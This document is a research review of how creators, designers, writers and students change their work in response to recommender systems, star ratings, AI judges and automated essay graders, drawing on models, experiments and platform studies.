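Creators in those models can't improve their work by spending more on it. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models creators who choose both genre and quality. The direction of a work's embedding represents its genre, and the embedding's length represents its quality. The platform shows each person the work whose embedding has the highest inner product with their own, and the creator earns one unit per person won. The cost of producing a work is its embedding's length raised to the power β, so costs rise more steeply with quality when β is larger.

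In a simple case, one group of viewers cares only about drama and an equally large group cares only about comedy. A film with one unit of drama has length 1 and costs 1, and so does a film with one unit of comedy, so making both costs 2. A single film with one unit of each has length √2 and costs 2^(β/2), which is 1.41 if β is 1 and 4 if β is 4. The costs are equal when β is 2, which is also where creators start to specialise in this case.

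More generally, for two equally large groups whose tastes point in directions separated by an angle θ, the threshold is

β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

Creators converge when β, which measures how steeply costs rise, is below a threshold. The threshold is 2 when the groups' tastes are at right angles, 4 when they are 60 degrees apart, and about 15 when they are 30 degrees apart. The more similar the groups are, the more steeply costs must rise before anyone specialises.

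Jagadeesan and colleagues also give an exact condition for any audience. Each work of length 1 or less has a list of its values to each person, with each value raised to the power β. All creators can settle on one genre if and only if no average of these lists has entries with a larger product than those of the best single list. For the drama and comedy groups with β = 4, the evenly balanced film gives (1/4, 1/4), with a product of 1/16. The average of a pure drama and a pure comedy is (1/2, 1/2), with a product of 1/4, so the creators specialise.

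Unlike the n/(n + 1) rule, this condition does not depend on the number of creators. When more creators compete in one genre, each puts in less effort, so the best rival remains just as hard to beat. A newcomer therefore has no more reason to leave a crowded genre than a less crowded one.

When β is above the threshold and the number of creators is finite, creators in this model spread over infinitely many blends of the two tastes, rather than splitting into one creator per group. In the drama and comedy case with two creators, the evenly balanced film is still the most likely choice. Creators divide cleanly into two genres only in the limit of infinitely many creators.

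Variety can also weaken competition. When all creators make the same genre, they compete by spending on quality until they have no profit left. In the specialised case with two creators and β = 4, each spends 0.5 and earns 1 on average. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that less competition might lower quality, in which case diversity could rise while quality falls, but they leave the question for later work.

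The scorer's design also affects whether creators specialise. On MovieLens data, Jagadeesan and colleagues found that the estimated threshold for specialisation generally fell as they gave the recommender more features to describe people's tastes. A recommender with few features treats people with different tastes as similar, so creators have less reason to serve them separately.

| Model | What production costs | Audience | How scores determine exposure | What creators make if they converge |
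| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hron and colleagues | Nothing, with quality fixed | Any fixed mix of tastes | Higher scores bring more exposure, with adjustable randomness | A match for the average taste |
| Jagadeesan and colleagues | More for higher quality, at a rate set by β | Any fixed mix of non-negative tastes | Each person sees the top-scoring work | The compromise with the largest product of values across people |
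| Acharya and colleagues | Nothing, but each creator has a fixed total to divide among features | Some interest in every feature, or in only one | In proportion to scores, or with adjustable randomness | The most popular single feature |

In all three models, creators know what the audience likes and can make exactly the work they intend. Hron and colleagues think this assumption is roughly true of professional YouTubers, who have detailed audience statistics and learn by trial and error. It is probably less true of someone who posts occasionally.

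### Real effort and gaming

In these models, a higher score for a person always means that the person likes the work more, but real scores also respond to tricks. Suppose that an hour of reporting adds 2 points to an article's predicted engagement, while an hour making the headline more sensational adds 3. A writer who cares only about the score will work on the headline. Such a writer will put effort into improving the work only when that adds more points per hour than the tricks do.

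Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's 2019 work belongs to research on how people respond to classifiers when they can improve for real. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, studied creators who compete for an audience by combining quality, q, with gaming tricks, g. In their main example:

engagement = q + g

creator's cost = q + γg

user's benefit = q − g/t + α

Here γ is the effort that tricks take relative to quality and is below 1, t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the user's benefit from a work that took no effort. The platform recommends the most engaging work whose benefit to the user is at least zero, because a user who expected a negative benefit would not consume it.

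Quality and tricks rise together. If t and α are both 1, users will accept a work with one unit of tricks and no quality, but a work with three units of tricks needs two units of quality. The most heavily gamed works therefore also have the most quality, at least when all users have the same tolerance.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who rated posts in their feeds by how angry each author seemed. They treated anger as a gaming trick and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support, because likes are themselves a form of engagement, and angry posts might attract more of them without being any better.

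More strangely, making tricks more expensive can lower the average quality of what people consume. Suppose that α is 0, t is 1 and a creator will spend at most 1 to win the audience. Users then require as much quality as tricks. If tricks are free, the creator can afford one unit of quality. If tricks cost half as much as quality, the creator can afford only two-thirds of a unit, because they must also pay for the tricks. Immorlica and colleagues infer that publishing a ranking algorithm, as Twitter did, might improve quality by sparing creators the expense of working out how to game it.

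That advice depends on tricks remaining easier than improving quality. If a platform could make a trick harder than raising engagement by the same amount through quality, creators in this example would have no reason to use it. Strict enforcement could therefore be better than no enforcement, while partial enforcement could be worse.

Higher quality doesn't necessarily leave users better off here, because creators can use it to make room for more tricks. If tricks are free and all users are identical, creators add tricks until the user's benefit is zero. If recommendations were random, creators would have no reason to invest in quality or tricks, and users would get a benefit of α, which leaves them better off whenever α is positive. With two kinds of user, either system can be better for users.

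Differences in tolerance can also reduce quality by splitting the market. In one case that Immorlica and colleagues construct, users fall into N groups with well-separated tolerances and tricks are free. Each creator targets one group and spends little on quality because the audience is so small. Average quality is at most 1/N, or 0.1 with ten groups, compared with 0.67 if the platform ranks works by quality alone. In a similar case with many groups, total engagement, which the platform set out to maximise, also falls below what a quality ranking would achieve.

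### Agreement on craft and disagreement on taste

Creators can specialise in different tastes only if people's tastes differ. Creative professionals seem to agree more about craft than about taste, and an average score hides their disagreement. Suppose half a panel gives a bold poster 5 out of 5 and the other half gives it 1, while everyone gives a plain poster 3.5. The plain poster has the higher average, 3.5 to 3, although half the panel strongly prefers the bold one.

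Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 judgments from 28 professionals on the freelance network Contra for *The Human Creativity Benchmark*. The professionals compared AI-generated advertising images, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop apps, and rated each from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked. They agreed more about whether a work followed the prompt than about how good it looked, though the paper gives no separate agreement figures for the two. For one advertising image, ratings of visual appeal ranged from 1 to 4. One reviewer found it "editorial and stylish" and another thought it looked cheap.

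Reviewers' agreement also depended on the stage of work. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which is 0 when people's rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For advertising images, agreement rose from 0.35 for early ideas to 0.55 for nearly finished work, when reviewers commented more on checkable matters such as typography. For landing pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the last stage all the pages worked, and reviewers increasingly explained their choices by personal preference.

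The landing-page result may also reflect chance, since even people with the same taste will often rank works differently when the works are close in quality. Craft and taste weren't cleanly separated either, since ratings of usability and visual appeal had a correlation of 0.82 in the last stage. The exact figures are also uncertain because each kind of work had only about five reviewers.

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports how much designers agreed on each of nine criteria. Two panels of five designers ranked images from four AI models, with 80 prompts for each criterion. Agreement was modest even on the most checkable criterion, whether an image contained the text that the prompt asked for. That criterion had the highest agreement, with a mean Kendall's τ (a rank correlation, unrelated to the temperature above) of 0.22. Colour harmony had the lowest, at 0.10. Given a pair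 of images, two designers chose the same one about 61% of the time for correct text and 55% for colour harmony, compared with 50% by chance.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the designers belonged to rival camps. They looked for cycles, in which a majority prefers image 1 to image 2, image 2 to image 3, and image 3 to image 1. Random rankings would produce a cycle for about 21% of prompts, and the researchers expected rival camps to produce more. Cycles were less common than that on every criterion, at between 6% and 15% of prompts, though only four of the nine differences were statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the designers shared a weak common order of preference, with individual noise added.

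If so, an average score loses less than Hopkins and colleagues suggest, because creators can't cater to noise. But the cycle test can miss real differences in taste. Two camps with exactly opposite rankings would produce no cycles, since the majority would always follow the larger camp. The positive average agreement rules out an even split between such camps, but not milder differences. Asking the same designers to judge the same images again would help distinguish taste from noise, because designers with stable tastes should give the same answer twice.

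Existing scorers capture little of even the preferences that designers share. Zhu and colleagues tested nine automated judges, all open models or specialised image scorers, and found that they agreed with the designers' majority choice between 50% and 54% of the time. A small model trained on the designers' own rankings reached 61%. The test did not include any of the strongest commercial models. A designer who optimised against one of the nine judges would get guidance on taste that was close to chance, whatever the audience.

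### Conditions that researchers can test

The models predict that creators will converge under the following conditions:

- The platform ranks works for everyone by one average score. A switch to personal scores should then increase variety, but only if the minority audience is large enough to support a creator.
- Recommendations contain a lot of randomness. A platform that adds more should see creators' work become more alike after they have had time to adapt.
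- Creators earn from views, there are few of them, and the minority is small. Paying for engagement should bring in some niche work, with the largest effect where there are only two or three creators.
- One work can please several groups cheaply. A tool that halves every production cost shouldn't change whether creators specialise in the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, since only the steepness of costs matters there. A tool that makes it easier to excel in several ways at once should make their work more alike.
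- The scorer distinguishes few differences in taste. Adding features should encourage specialisation even if the audience stays the same.

Researchers could tell the models apart by observing what happens when more creators enter a market. If creators cannot compete on quality, some should move into niches that were previously too small, but if they compete mainly on quality, new entrants should not change whether creators converge or specialise.

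Ordinary platform experiments are poorly suited to testing whether creators converge or specialise. Hron and colleagues point out that a platform can randomly assign users to two versions of an algorithm, but can't easily assign creators this way without restricting who sees their work. Creators also take time to adapt, so a short experiment mostly measures how users respond to existing works. Small competitions in which a few publishers write for the same ranking avoid some of these problems.

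## How do individual designers and writers change their work when it is scored?

Creators can respond to a score they have received, as when a designer gets five stars for a logo and then submits a near-copy. They can also respond to a belief about what the scorer will reward, which may be wrong, as when a job applicant leaves out jokes because they expect software to read the application. The most detailed evidence on responses to scores comes from contests scored by people, while experiments with AI judges have mostly measured responses to beliefs.

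### Star ratings in logo contests

Gross (2018), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied 122 contests from late 2013 on a platform where small businesses and non-profits, called sponsors, buy logos from freelance designers. The sponsor posts a brief and rates designs from one to five stars during the contest. Only the winner gets paid, usually a few hundred dollars. The average contest drew 96 designs from 33 designers, and fewer than three of those designs got five stars. Designers could see their rivals' entries and the overall spread of ratings, but not the ratings of individual rival designs.

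The stars were informative. One five-star design raised a designer's chance of winning as much as 12 four-star designs or 137 three-star designs.

Gross measured originality with an algorithm that reduces images to their basic shapes and outlines and rates the similarity of two images from 0 to 1. Two logos that shared a circular frame but little else scored 0.31, while two that differed mainly in their font scored 0.71. Gross compared each new design with the same designer's best-rated earlier work. A second algorithm gave similar results.

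When no rival had five stars, designers who had received five stars made their next designs more than twice as similar to their earlier work as designers with only low ratings did. At the average prize of about $250, the difference was 0.32 on the similarity scale. This difference shrank by 0.21, or about two-thirds, when rivals also had five stars, whether there was one such rival or several.

Gross also measured the change from one design to the next. At the average prize, similarity jumps by about 0.65 after a first five-star rating, or by 0.43 less if a rival also has a top rating, and the response is still large enough to see with the naked eye. The jump Gross reports is about 0.9, which would make the next design almost a replica, but that figure is for a contest with no prize. The same regression subtracts 0.11 for every $100 of prize money.

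Designers who get five stars may differ from other designers in many ways, so Gross relied on the timing of the ratings. Sponsors logged in at irregular hours, and how long they took to rate a design was unrelated to the rating. Two designers with equally good logos could therefore have different information about ratings when they started their next ones. Designers' choices were related to the ratings they had seen but not to ratings the sponsor had yet to give. The estimate for those later ratings is imprecise, but the test would probably have detected an effect as large as the main one. Written requests for changes are another possible explanation, but in a separate sample, sponsors commented on fewer than 8% of designs and didn't ask for specific changes more often when a strong rival was present.

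High ratings made each designer's own work more repetitive, but they didn't make designers copy one another. Ninety percent of designs had a similarity of 0.27 or less to the best-rated rival work. Designers in these contests had little chance to copy, unlike people in remix communities, because the platform banned copying and they didn't know which rival logos had done well.

### Rivals, risk and giving up

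Gross explains the effect of rivals with a model in which a designer can stop, tweak an existing design or try something original. The chance of winning is the total quality of the designer's entries divided by the total quality of everyone's entries. Suppose that the designer's first logo has a quality of 1. A tweak adds a second logo of quality 1, while an original design has a 40% chance of quality 3 and a 60% chance of quality ⅓. The chances of winning are then:

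| Rivals' total quality | If the designer stops | After a tweak | After an original design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 67% | 80% | 79% |
| 5 | 17% | 29% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 4.5% |

A designer who is well ahead does slightly better with a safe tweak because an outstanding second logo would add little, while a designer who is behind needs the outstanding logo. In the last row, an original design is better than a tweak, but it raises the chance of winning by only about 2.5 percentage points. That is worth roughly $6 when the prize is $250, so a designer whose time is worth more than that will stop.

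Real designers behaved similarly. Gross counted a design as a tweak if its similarity to any of the designer's earlier entries was at least 0.7, and as original if it was 0.3 or less. Near the end of a contest, a designer with five stars and no top-rated rival had a 46% chance of submitting a tweak and continuing to compete. With exactly one top-rated rival, the designer had a 52% chance of submitting something original and continuing, the highest for any level of competition. With three or more, the designer's current entry had a nearly 70% chance of being their last.

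It is harder to tell whether the original designs were worth the risk. Sponsors rated them lower on average than tweaks of five-star work, but five stars is the top rating, so a designer who already had it could only match it or fall below it. Gross therefore hired five professional designers to rate all 316 five-star logos from 1 to 10, and left one out of the analysis for giving the lowest mark too often. The other four rated original designs about 0.7 points higher than tweaks on average, but disagreed more about the original designs.

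This supports the idea that original work has greater potential, but the panel saw only logos that had already earned five stars, not the original designs that the sponsor had rated lower. Its ratings therefore can't show that a designer with a top-rated logo does better, on average, by starting again.

### What feedback did to quality and participation

In a companion study of 4,294 contests on the same platform, Gross (2017), in *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development*, asked whether ratings helped designers improve. The comparison is between designers whose first logo got the same rating, some of whom saw it before submitting a second logo and some of whom didn't:

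| Rating of first design | Second design rated higher, rating not yet seen | Second design rated higher, rating seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 star | 26% | 51% |
| 2 stars | 27% | 41% |
| 3 stars | 17% | 26% |
| 4 stars | 6% | 11% |

The gap can't be explained by bad luck evening out, because that would help both groups equally. Designers who wait for a rating might be more diligent, but Gross found similar improvements between successive entries by the same designer, before and after a new rating arrived.

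Ratings also drove designers away. About 30% of designers whose first rating was one star submitted another design to that contest, compared with 61% of those whose first rating was four or five stars. Sponsors who rated every design attracted about 14 fewer designers and 20 fewer designs than sponsors who rated none. But they were much more likely to find a logo they were willing to pay for. Raising the prize by $300 would have had about the same effect on that likelihood.

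Sponsors who rate everything may also be better clients in other ways, so Gross modelled designers' costs and simulated contests under different rules. Rating every design produced 5.5 times as many five-star designs as rating none, despite lower participation. The number of five-star designs barely rose when ratings affected only who stayed in the contest, but it rose almost ninefold when they affected only how designers improved their work. Most of the benefit therefore came from guidance, though the multiples depend on the model's assumptions about how designers decide when to stop.

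### What may carry over to automated scores

The sponsors who chose the winners also gave all of these ratings, so a high rating is close to the designer's actual goal if that goal is to please the client. In the companion study, "improvement" means that the sponsor liked the next logo better, which is what the designer was trying to achieve. A click predictor has no such connection to what a publisher wants. The contests therefore provide little evidence about scores rising faster than quality.

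Designers also had very little opportunity to optimise their work against the ratings. The median designer in the larger sample submitted two designs to a contest and received one rating, whereas a copywriter with a click predictor can get a dozen scores in a few minutes.

This part of the finding probably carries over to automated scores, because the choice between a safe variation and a risky new idea doesn't depend on who gives the score. People who have found something that scores well tend to stick with it unless they have a reason to take a risk. In the contests, strong rivals gave designers that reason, but designers knew about them only because the platform showed the spread of ratings. A tool that shows a writer only the predicted click rate of the current draft gives no information about rivals, so the writer may keep making small changes to the same idea, as designers without top-rated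 rivals did.

An automated score could push people further in that direction. Five stars is the maximum, so designers couldn't tell from the rating whether a tweak to a top-rated logo had improved it. A predicted click rate can rise from 1.21% to 1.22%, so designers can see a gain from even a tiny change. But an automated scorer can also rate a risky idea in seconds, so trying one takes less time. Gross's data can't show which effect would be stronger.

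### Writing captions for an AI judge

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested whether people write differently when only the judge changes. In November 2024 they asked 208 people to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs. They told 103 that a person would judge the captions and 105 that ChatGPT would. Both judges assessed how interesting, effortful and accurate the captions were, and each caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned a dollar. While writing, participants saw a character count and a reminder of who the judge was, but no scores. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what they believed about the judge.

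| | Human judge | ChatGPT judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from people, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Almog and colleagues used pasted text as a sign that someone had used an outside tool such as a chatbot. They had both people and ChatGPT grade every caption, regardless of which judge its writer expected. In the unadjusted grades, ChatGPT preferred the captions written for a person, but the human graders slightly preferred those written for ChatGPT. These grades therefore do not show the paper's main conclusion, that quality falls when people write for an AI.

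The conclusion depends on comparing captions of equal length. In that comparison, both kinds of grader gave lower grades to captions written for ChatGPT, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. Without the adjustment for length, human graders gave these captions grades 0.10 points higher. But human graders also gave about one extra point for every 100 characters, and a typical caption written for ChatGPT was 22 characters longer, so its expected advantage was about 0.22 points. Its grade was therefore about 0.12 points lower than expected for its length.

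This adjustment can mislead because the judge affected how much people wrote. Suppose everyone writes 20 characters more for an AI than for a person. Someone who writes a 250-character caption for ChatGPT would have written 230 characters for a person, but the adjustment compares their caption with one from someone who writes 250 for a person. If people who naturally write more also write better, the captions for ChatGPT will look worse even if nobody's writing has declined. The adjusted figure may still be useful to an employer who wants good captions of a fixed length. An employer who takes whatever people submit should look at the unadjusted grades, which depend on the grader.

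The unadjusted differences are also less certain than they look. The tests appear to treat all 4,160 captions as independent, although each person wrote 20 of them. If differences between people accounted for 30% of the variation in grades, chance could easily explain both the apparent advantage in the human grades and ChatGPT's preference for the other group. Almog and colleagues did account for multiple captions from the same person in their length-adjusted results.

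Pasting explains much of the human graders' preference for captions written for ChatGPT. They gave higher grades to captions with pasted text, and people who expected ChatGPT to judge them pasted twice as often. The human graders' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups when captions with and without pasted text were analysed separately. ChatGPT preferred the captions written for a person in both cases, so the use of outside tools can't account for its preference.

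Almog and colleagues suspect that people wrote shorter captions for a human judge because they expected a person to like concise writing. That expectation would have been wrong, because the human graders rewarded length about twice as strongly as ChatGPT did. People may also care less about impressing a machine. Those with a human judge said a high score would please them more (4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.09 for those judged by a machine).

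### Beliefs about what an AI values

People seem to have similar expectations of AI judges. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people, mostly about applying for jobs or college places. When people thought an AI would assess them, they presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

In one experiment, people rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. They averaged 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI. The differences are modest on average but could change who gets selected. If an employer accepted everyone who scored above 6, 27% of the participants would get in under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

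Two of the studies tested directly whether people's beliefs about the assessor changed how they presented themselves. Participants hoping to join a paid research pool ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. In one study, some of those with an AI assessor first wrote down reasons why their expectations of it might be wrong. They then presented themselves much as people with a human assessor did. In the other study, some participants wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, then presented themselves as less analytical than people with a human assessor. The writing exercises did not change the supposed assessor, so the difference must have come from what people thought it would favour.

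These are self-descriptions, and a novelist who expects an AI judge may not react in the same way. In an exploratory result closer to creative work, people under AI assessment also described themselves as less creative and less inclined to take risks. Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), a summary for managers, suggests that candidates may also become more alike. That is plausible if they all hold the same belief about AI, but a shift in the average doesn't establish it, because candidates who all shifted by the same amount would still differ from one another as much as before.

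In the logo contests, designers saw scores from a judge they knew to be human, whereas participants in the AI experiments knew or believed that the judge was an AI but saw no scores. An experiment could separate the effects of beliefs about the judge and of feedback by varying both whether people think the judge is a human or an AI and whether they see scores as they work. Feedback might correct some mistaken beliefs about what the judge rewards. For example, a caption writer who saw that a human judge rewarded detail would probably stop cutting it.

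### Essays written to fool automated graders

Automated essay grading has the longest record of people deliberately writing for a machine. Ellis Page, who developed the method in the 1960s, proposed that a computer could estimate the quality of an essay's diction from its share of uncommon words. E-rater, a grader from the US testing company Educational Testing Service (ETS), still measures word length and rarity. It combines these with other measures, such as grammatical errors and sentence variety, to predict the grade a person would give.

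ETS started looking for weaknesses in e-rater early. For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), experts in writing and computing tried to write essays that would get a higher or lower grade than they deserved. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that the experts found it easier to get too high a grade, which they could do just by repeating the same paragraphs. Later versions of e-rater send essays with that kind of repetition to a human grader.

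In 2014, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three undergraduates ran a more extreme test. They built the BABEL generator, which turns up to three keywords into an essay of pretentious nonsense. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that the generator's essays got high scores from all four automated graders the team could access: e-rater, LightSide, My Access and EASE. On a practice site for the Graduate Record Examination, a US test for postgraduate applicants, e-rater gave 38 BABEL essays between 4 and 6 out of 6, and 16 of them got the maximum. One of those 16 includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

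Length mattered a great deal. Of the 16 essays with the top score, 14 had between 950 and 999 words, and Perelman had lengthened essays by shuffling together paragraphs from two essays. But he reports on the web page *BABEL Generator* that e-rater gave another essay a 0, with a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

Milder gaming had much less effect on e-rater. Cahill and colleagues describe another 2014 study in which Bejar, Flor and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores didn't change. A BABEL essay is a clear case of extremal failure because it consists almost entirely of the features that e-rater counts, and has far more of them than any of the student essays used to set e-rater's formula.

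ETS responded with a detector, which Cahill and colleagues trained on BABEL essays and genuine ones. It distinguished the two without error. When applied to 434,656 real submissions, it flagged 76, all of which human graders had already given the lowest score or judged unscorable. But the scoring formula still had the same weakness. Perelman points out that the 2016 version of e-rater gave BABEL essays mostly 3s and 4s on the two graduate-school tasks, and mostly 4s and 5s on three tasks from other tests.

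Researchers have since tried BABEL essays on graders that use neural networks. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020), one such essay got 22 out of 30 from a grader called SkipFlow and 18 from another, MANN. MANN marked down rare words such as "legerdemain", so a student who had learned to use them to score well on e-rater would have lost marks. *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) describes a newer grader that also checks whether an essay is on topic. It detected BABEL essays easily but had more difficulty with genuine essays that contained only a few repeated sentences.

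These tests show that someone can fool a grader, but not whether students do. The 76 flagged submissions are weak evidence that students don't, because no student can use the BABEL generator in an exam room. Perelman expects students to memorise long words and pad their paragraphs instead, and a detector trained on complete nonsense would probably miss that.

E-rater graded essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human graders did, which may be a sign of such coaching. ETS researchers suggested in 2012 that some of these students had memorised long passages at coaching schools. A human grader might recognise such a passage as slightly off topic, while e-rater would score its grammar and structure highly. Perelman instead attributes the gap to e-rater missing many of the errors with articles that Mandarin speakers tend to make. If so, the students may not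 have changed their writing.

Students also write to a formula when people do the grading. Perelman cites a 1983 account of placement exams at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of papers that all used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The readers noticed because they had the whole batch in front of them, unlike a grader that scores each essay separately.

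## What do creators do when a recommender changes what it rewards?

Engineers at a social platform can change the score overnight, and millions of creators then have to work out what changed. Their responses are harder to study than entries to a logo contest because a platform usually changes the score for everyone at once, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison.

### From predicted responses to a place in the feed

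Many feeds, like X's, rank posts by a weighted combination of predicted responses. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the 2023 formula, from when X was still called Twitter, added up each response's predicted probability p times its weight w:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Some of Twitter's weights became public that year. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from a research centre at New York University, a like counted for half as much as a retweet and a reply for as much as 27 retweets. Suppose the ranker makes these predictions for two posts:

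| Post | Like (weight 0.5) | Retweet (weight 1) | Reply (weight 27) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A striking photograph | 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.205 |
| A provocative question | 4% | 1% | 2% | 0.570 |

The question scores almost three times as high as the photograph. If a reply counted only as much as a retweet, the photograph would score higher, at 0.075 to 0.050. A change to one weight can therefore reverse their ranking even if the predictions, the posts and the readers stay the same.

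Creators seldom know how much weight a recommender gives each predicted reaction. X published the code of a newer ranker without the weights, as heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* points out, so people can see that a predicted block lowers a post's score and a predicted reply raises it, but not by how much. The older ranker used hundreds of features that engineers had defined by hand, such as whether a post contained images. The newer one learns from each user's history instead, so creators can't look up a rule about images.

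Creators have to infer what the feed rewards from announcements, their own statistics and other creators, and they often get it wrong. YouTube tells creators on a help page that tags are not important and that its recommender has no information on which videos earn money, presumably because many creators believed otherwise. In late 2025, Gutelle (2025) described an apparent shift towards newer Shorts, YouTube's short videos, which the company had not announced. A creator whose older Shorts lost views at that time could easily have concluded that viewers were tired of them.

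A feed can also start rewarding different content without anyone deciding that it should. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform in spring 2022. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised the scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended once a user had received one of the videos. These users spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night that week and 2.18% more overall, and their usage stayed higher for weeks. Luo and colleagues think the ranker learned from these users' responses that it had been showing them too little celebrity content.

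About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. If the 2.18% increase in app use is an average over everyone in the treatment group, the additional people who received a reminder would have used the app about 13% more, which is a surprisingly large effect for one video of under thirty seconds. The reported outcomes cover viewers' usage and the make-up of their feeds, but not the volume, quality or variety of creators' work. Someone who made celebrity videos could still have gained viewers from the campaign without learning why.

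### Instagram's turn to video

In 2022 Instagram, which began as an app for sharing photographs, started to favour video. On 3 May its head announced a test of a more immersive feed. On 30 June the company said it would turn all videos shorter than 15 minutes into reels, its short-video format. Users including Kim Kardashian and Kylie Jenner protested, and in late July Instagram said it would reconsider.

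Bauer and Soulié (2025), in *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news*, collected 23,283 posts by 20 French newspapers and magazines from February 2022 to April 2023. They compared the likes and comments on video posts with those on picture posts, before and after 3 May 2022.

They report that engagement with video rose by 45% relative to pictures, but that figure is a coefficient of 0.45 on the logarithm of engagement, which corresponds to a rise of about 57%. Some of this relative rise came from lower engagement with pictures. In July, adjusted for outlet and post type, engagement with pictures was 39% below its earlier level, while engagement with video was only about 13% above. The summer holidays may explain part of the fall.

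Video posts also kept getting less engagement than picture posts, which had about twice as much at the start of the period and 1.67 times as much at the end. Within the same outlet, a video drew about a quarter less engagement than a comparable picture post even after the change, and it cost more to make. An outlet that wanted only likes and comments on each post would have had little reason to switch to video.

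Some outlets did shift towards video. Bauer and Soulié found that an average outlet's daily share of posts with video rose from 22% to 29%, and that about five percentage points of the increase remained after adjustment. They report this as a 5% increase, but it is a relative rise of about 23%.

Most of the increase came late. The adjusted share was four points higher in May and June, one point higher in July (which could be chance), and six points higher from August onwards. In the weekly estimates, the lasting rise begins in September, after Instagram said it would reconsider. By November, weekly estimates of engagement no longer show any relative gain for video, but the outlets kept posting more of it.

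Bauer and Soulié attribute the delay to the cost of making videos and the time outlets needed to learn. The outlets may also have misread the change at first, since they put more pictures into each post from mid-May until the end of October. These explanations are plausible, but the delay makes it harder to be sure that the ranking caused the shift. Every outlet faced the new ranking, so the study has no comparison group for what they produced. They might have moved towards video that autumn anyway, for instance because of TikTok's popularity.

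The average also combines outlets that responded differently. Eight, including *Le Monde* and *Elle*, went from 18% video to 34%. The other twelve hardly changed: seven stayed below 10% on average and five stayed at around 50%. The share of all engagement going to the seven that used little video fell from 40% to 20%. That fall may not be a penalty for failing to adapt, because Bauer and Soulié sorted the outlets by how much video they ended up posting, and the ones that could afford more video may have been growing for other reasons.

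The turn to video probably increased the variety of formats. By the end of the period, the outlets published about as many picture posts as at the start and nearly twice as many video posts. The effective number of formats, calculated as in the first section, is 1.69 when video makes up 22% of posts and 1.83 when it makes up 29%. Rewarding a minority format increases variety until that format makes up half of all posts, and reduces it after that. This calculation ignores topic and style, which could have become more alike.

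The median video length rose, although the study's summary says that videos became shorter. The spread of lengths shrank, so the videos became more alike in length.

The study also reports that media quality improved, but it measured quality by resolution, which rose from an average of 1.44 million pixels to 1.70 million. Resolution is unrelated to the quality of the journalism, and it can rise without better filming. For example, switching from a square video of 1,080 by 1,080 pixels to a full-screen vertical one of 1,080 by 1,920 raises the count from 1.17 million to 2.07 million. The study therefore gives no sign that the outlets' work got worse, and hardly any evidence that it got better.

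### Experiments that gave creators more reach

Platforms can randomise how much exposure creators get, and a few have published the results. In one experiment, an Asian short-video platform took 960,401 creators with fewer than a thousand followers and ranked videos from about half of them higher for two weeks in March 2022. Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, found that the boosted creators got about 3.7 times as much exposure as the others and uploaded 5.87% more videos. If every doubling of exposure has the same percentage effect, each one would raise a small creator's output by about 3%.

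On Facebook the response was weaker still. The company randomly chose 2% of producers and showed their posts to more of their followers. These producers received 26% more likes but posted only 0.19% more, according to *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022). They were professional creators, who may already have been posting about as much as they could.

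People upload more when their feed shows fewer popular creators. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, reports a January 2021 experiment in which a video platform stopped recommending a random subset of its most popular creators to 10% of its users. Over eight days, those users watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more. Zeng and colleagues think that a feed full of popular creators makes the competition look too strong. A simpler possibility is that people with a less entertaining feed had more time to make videos.

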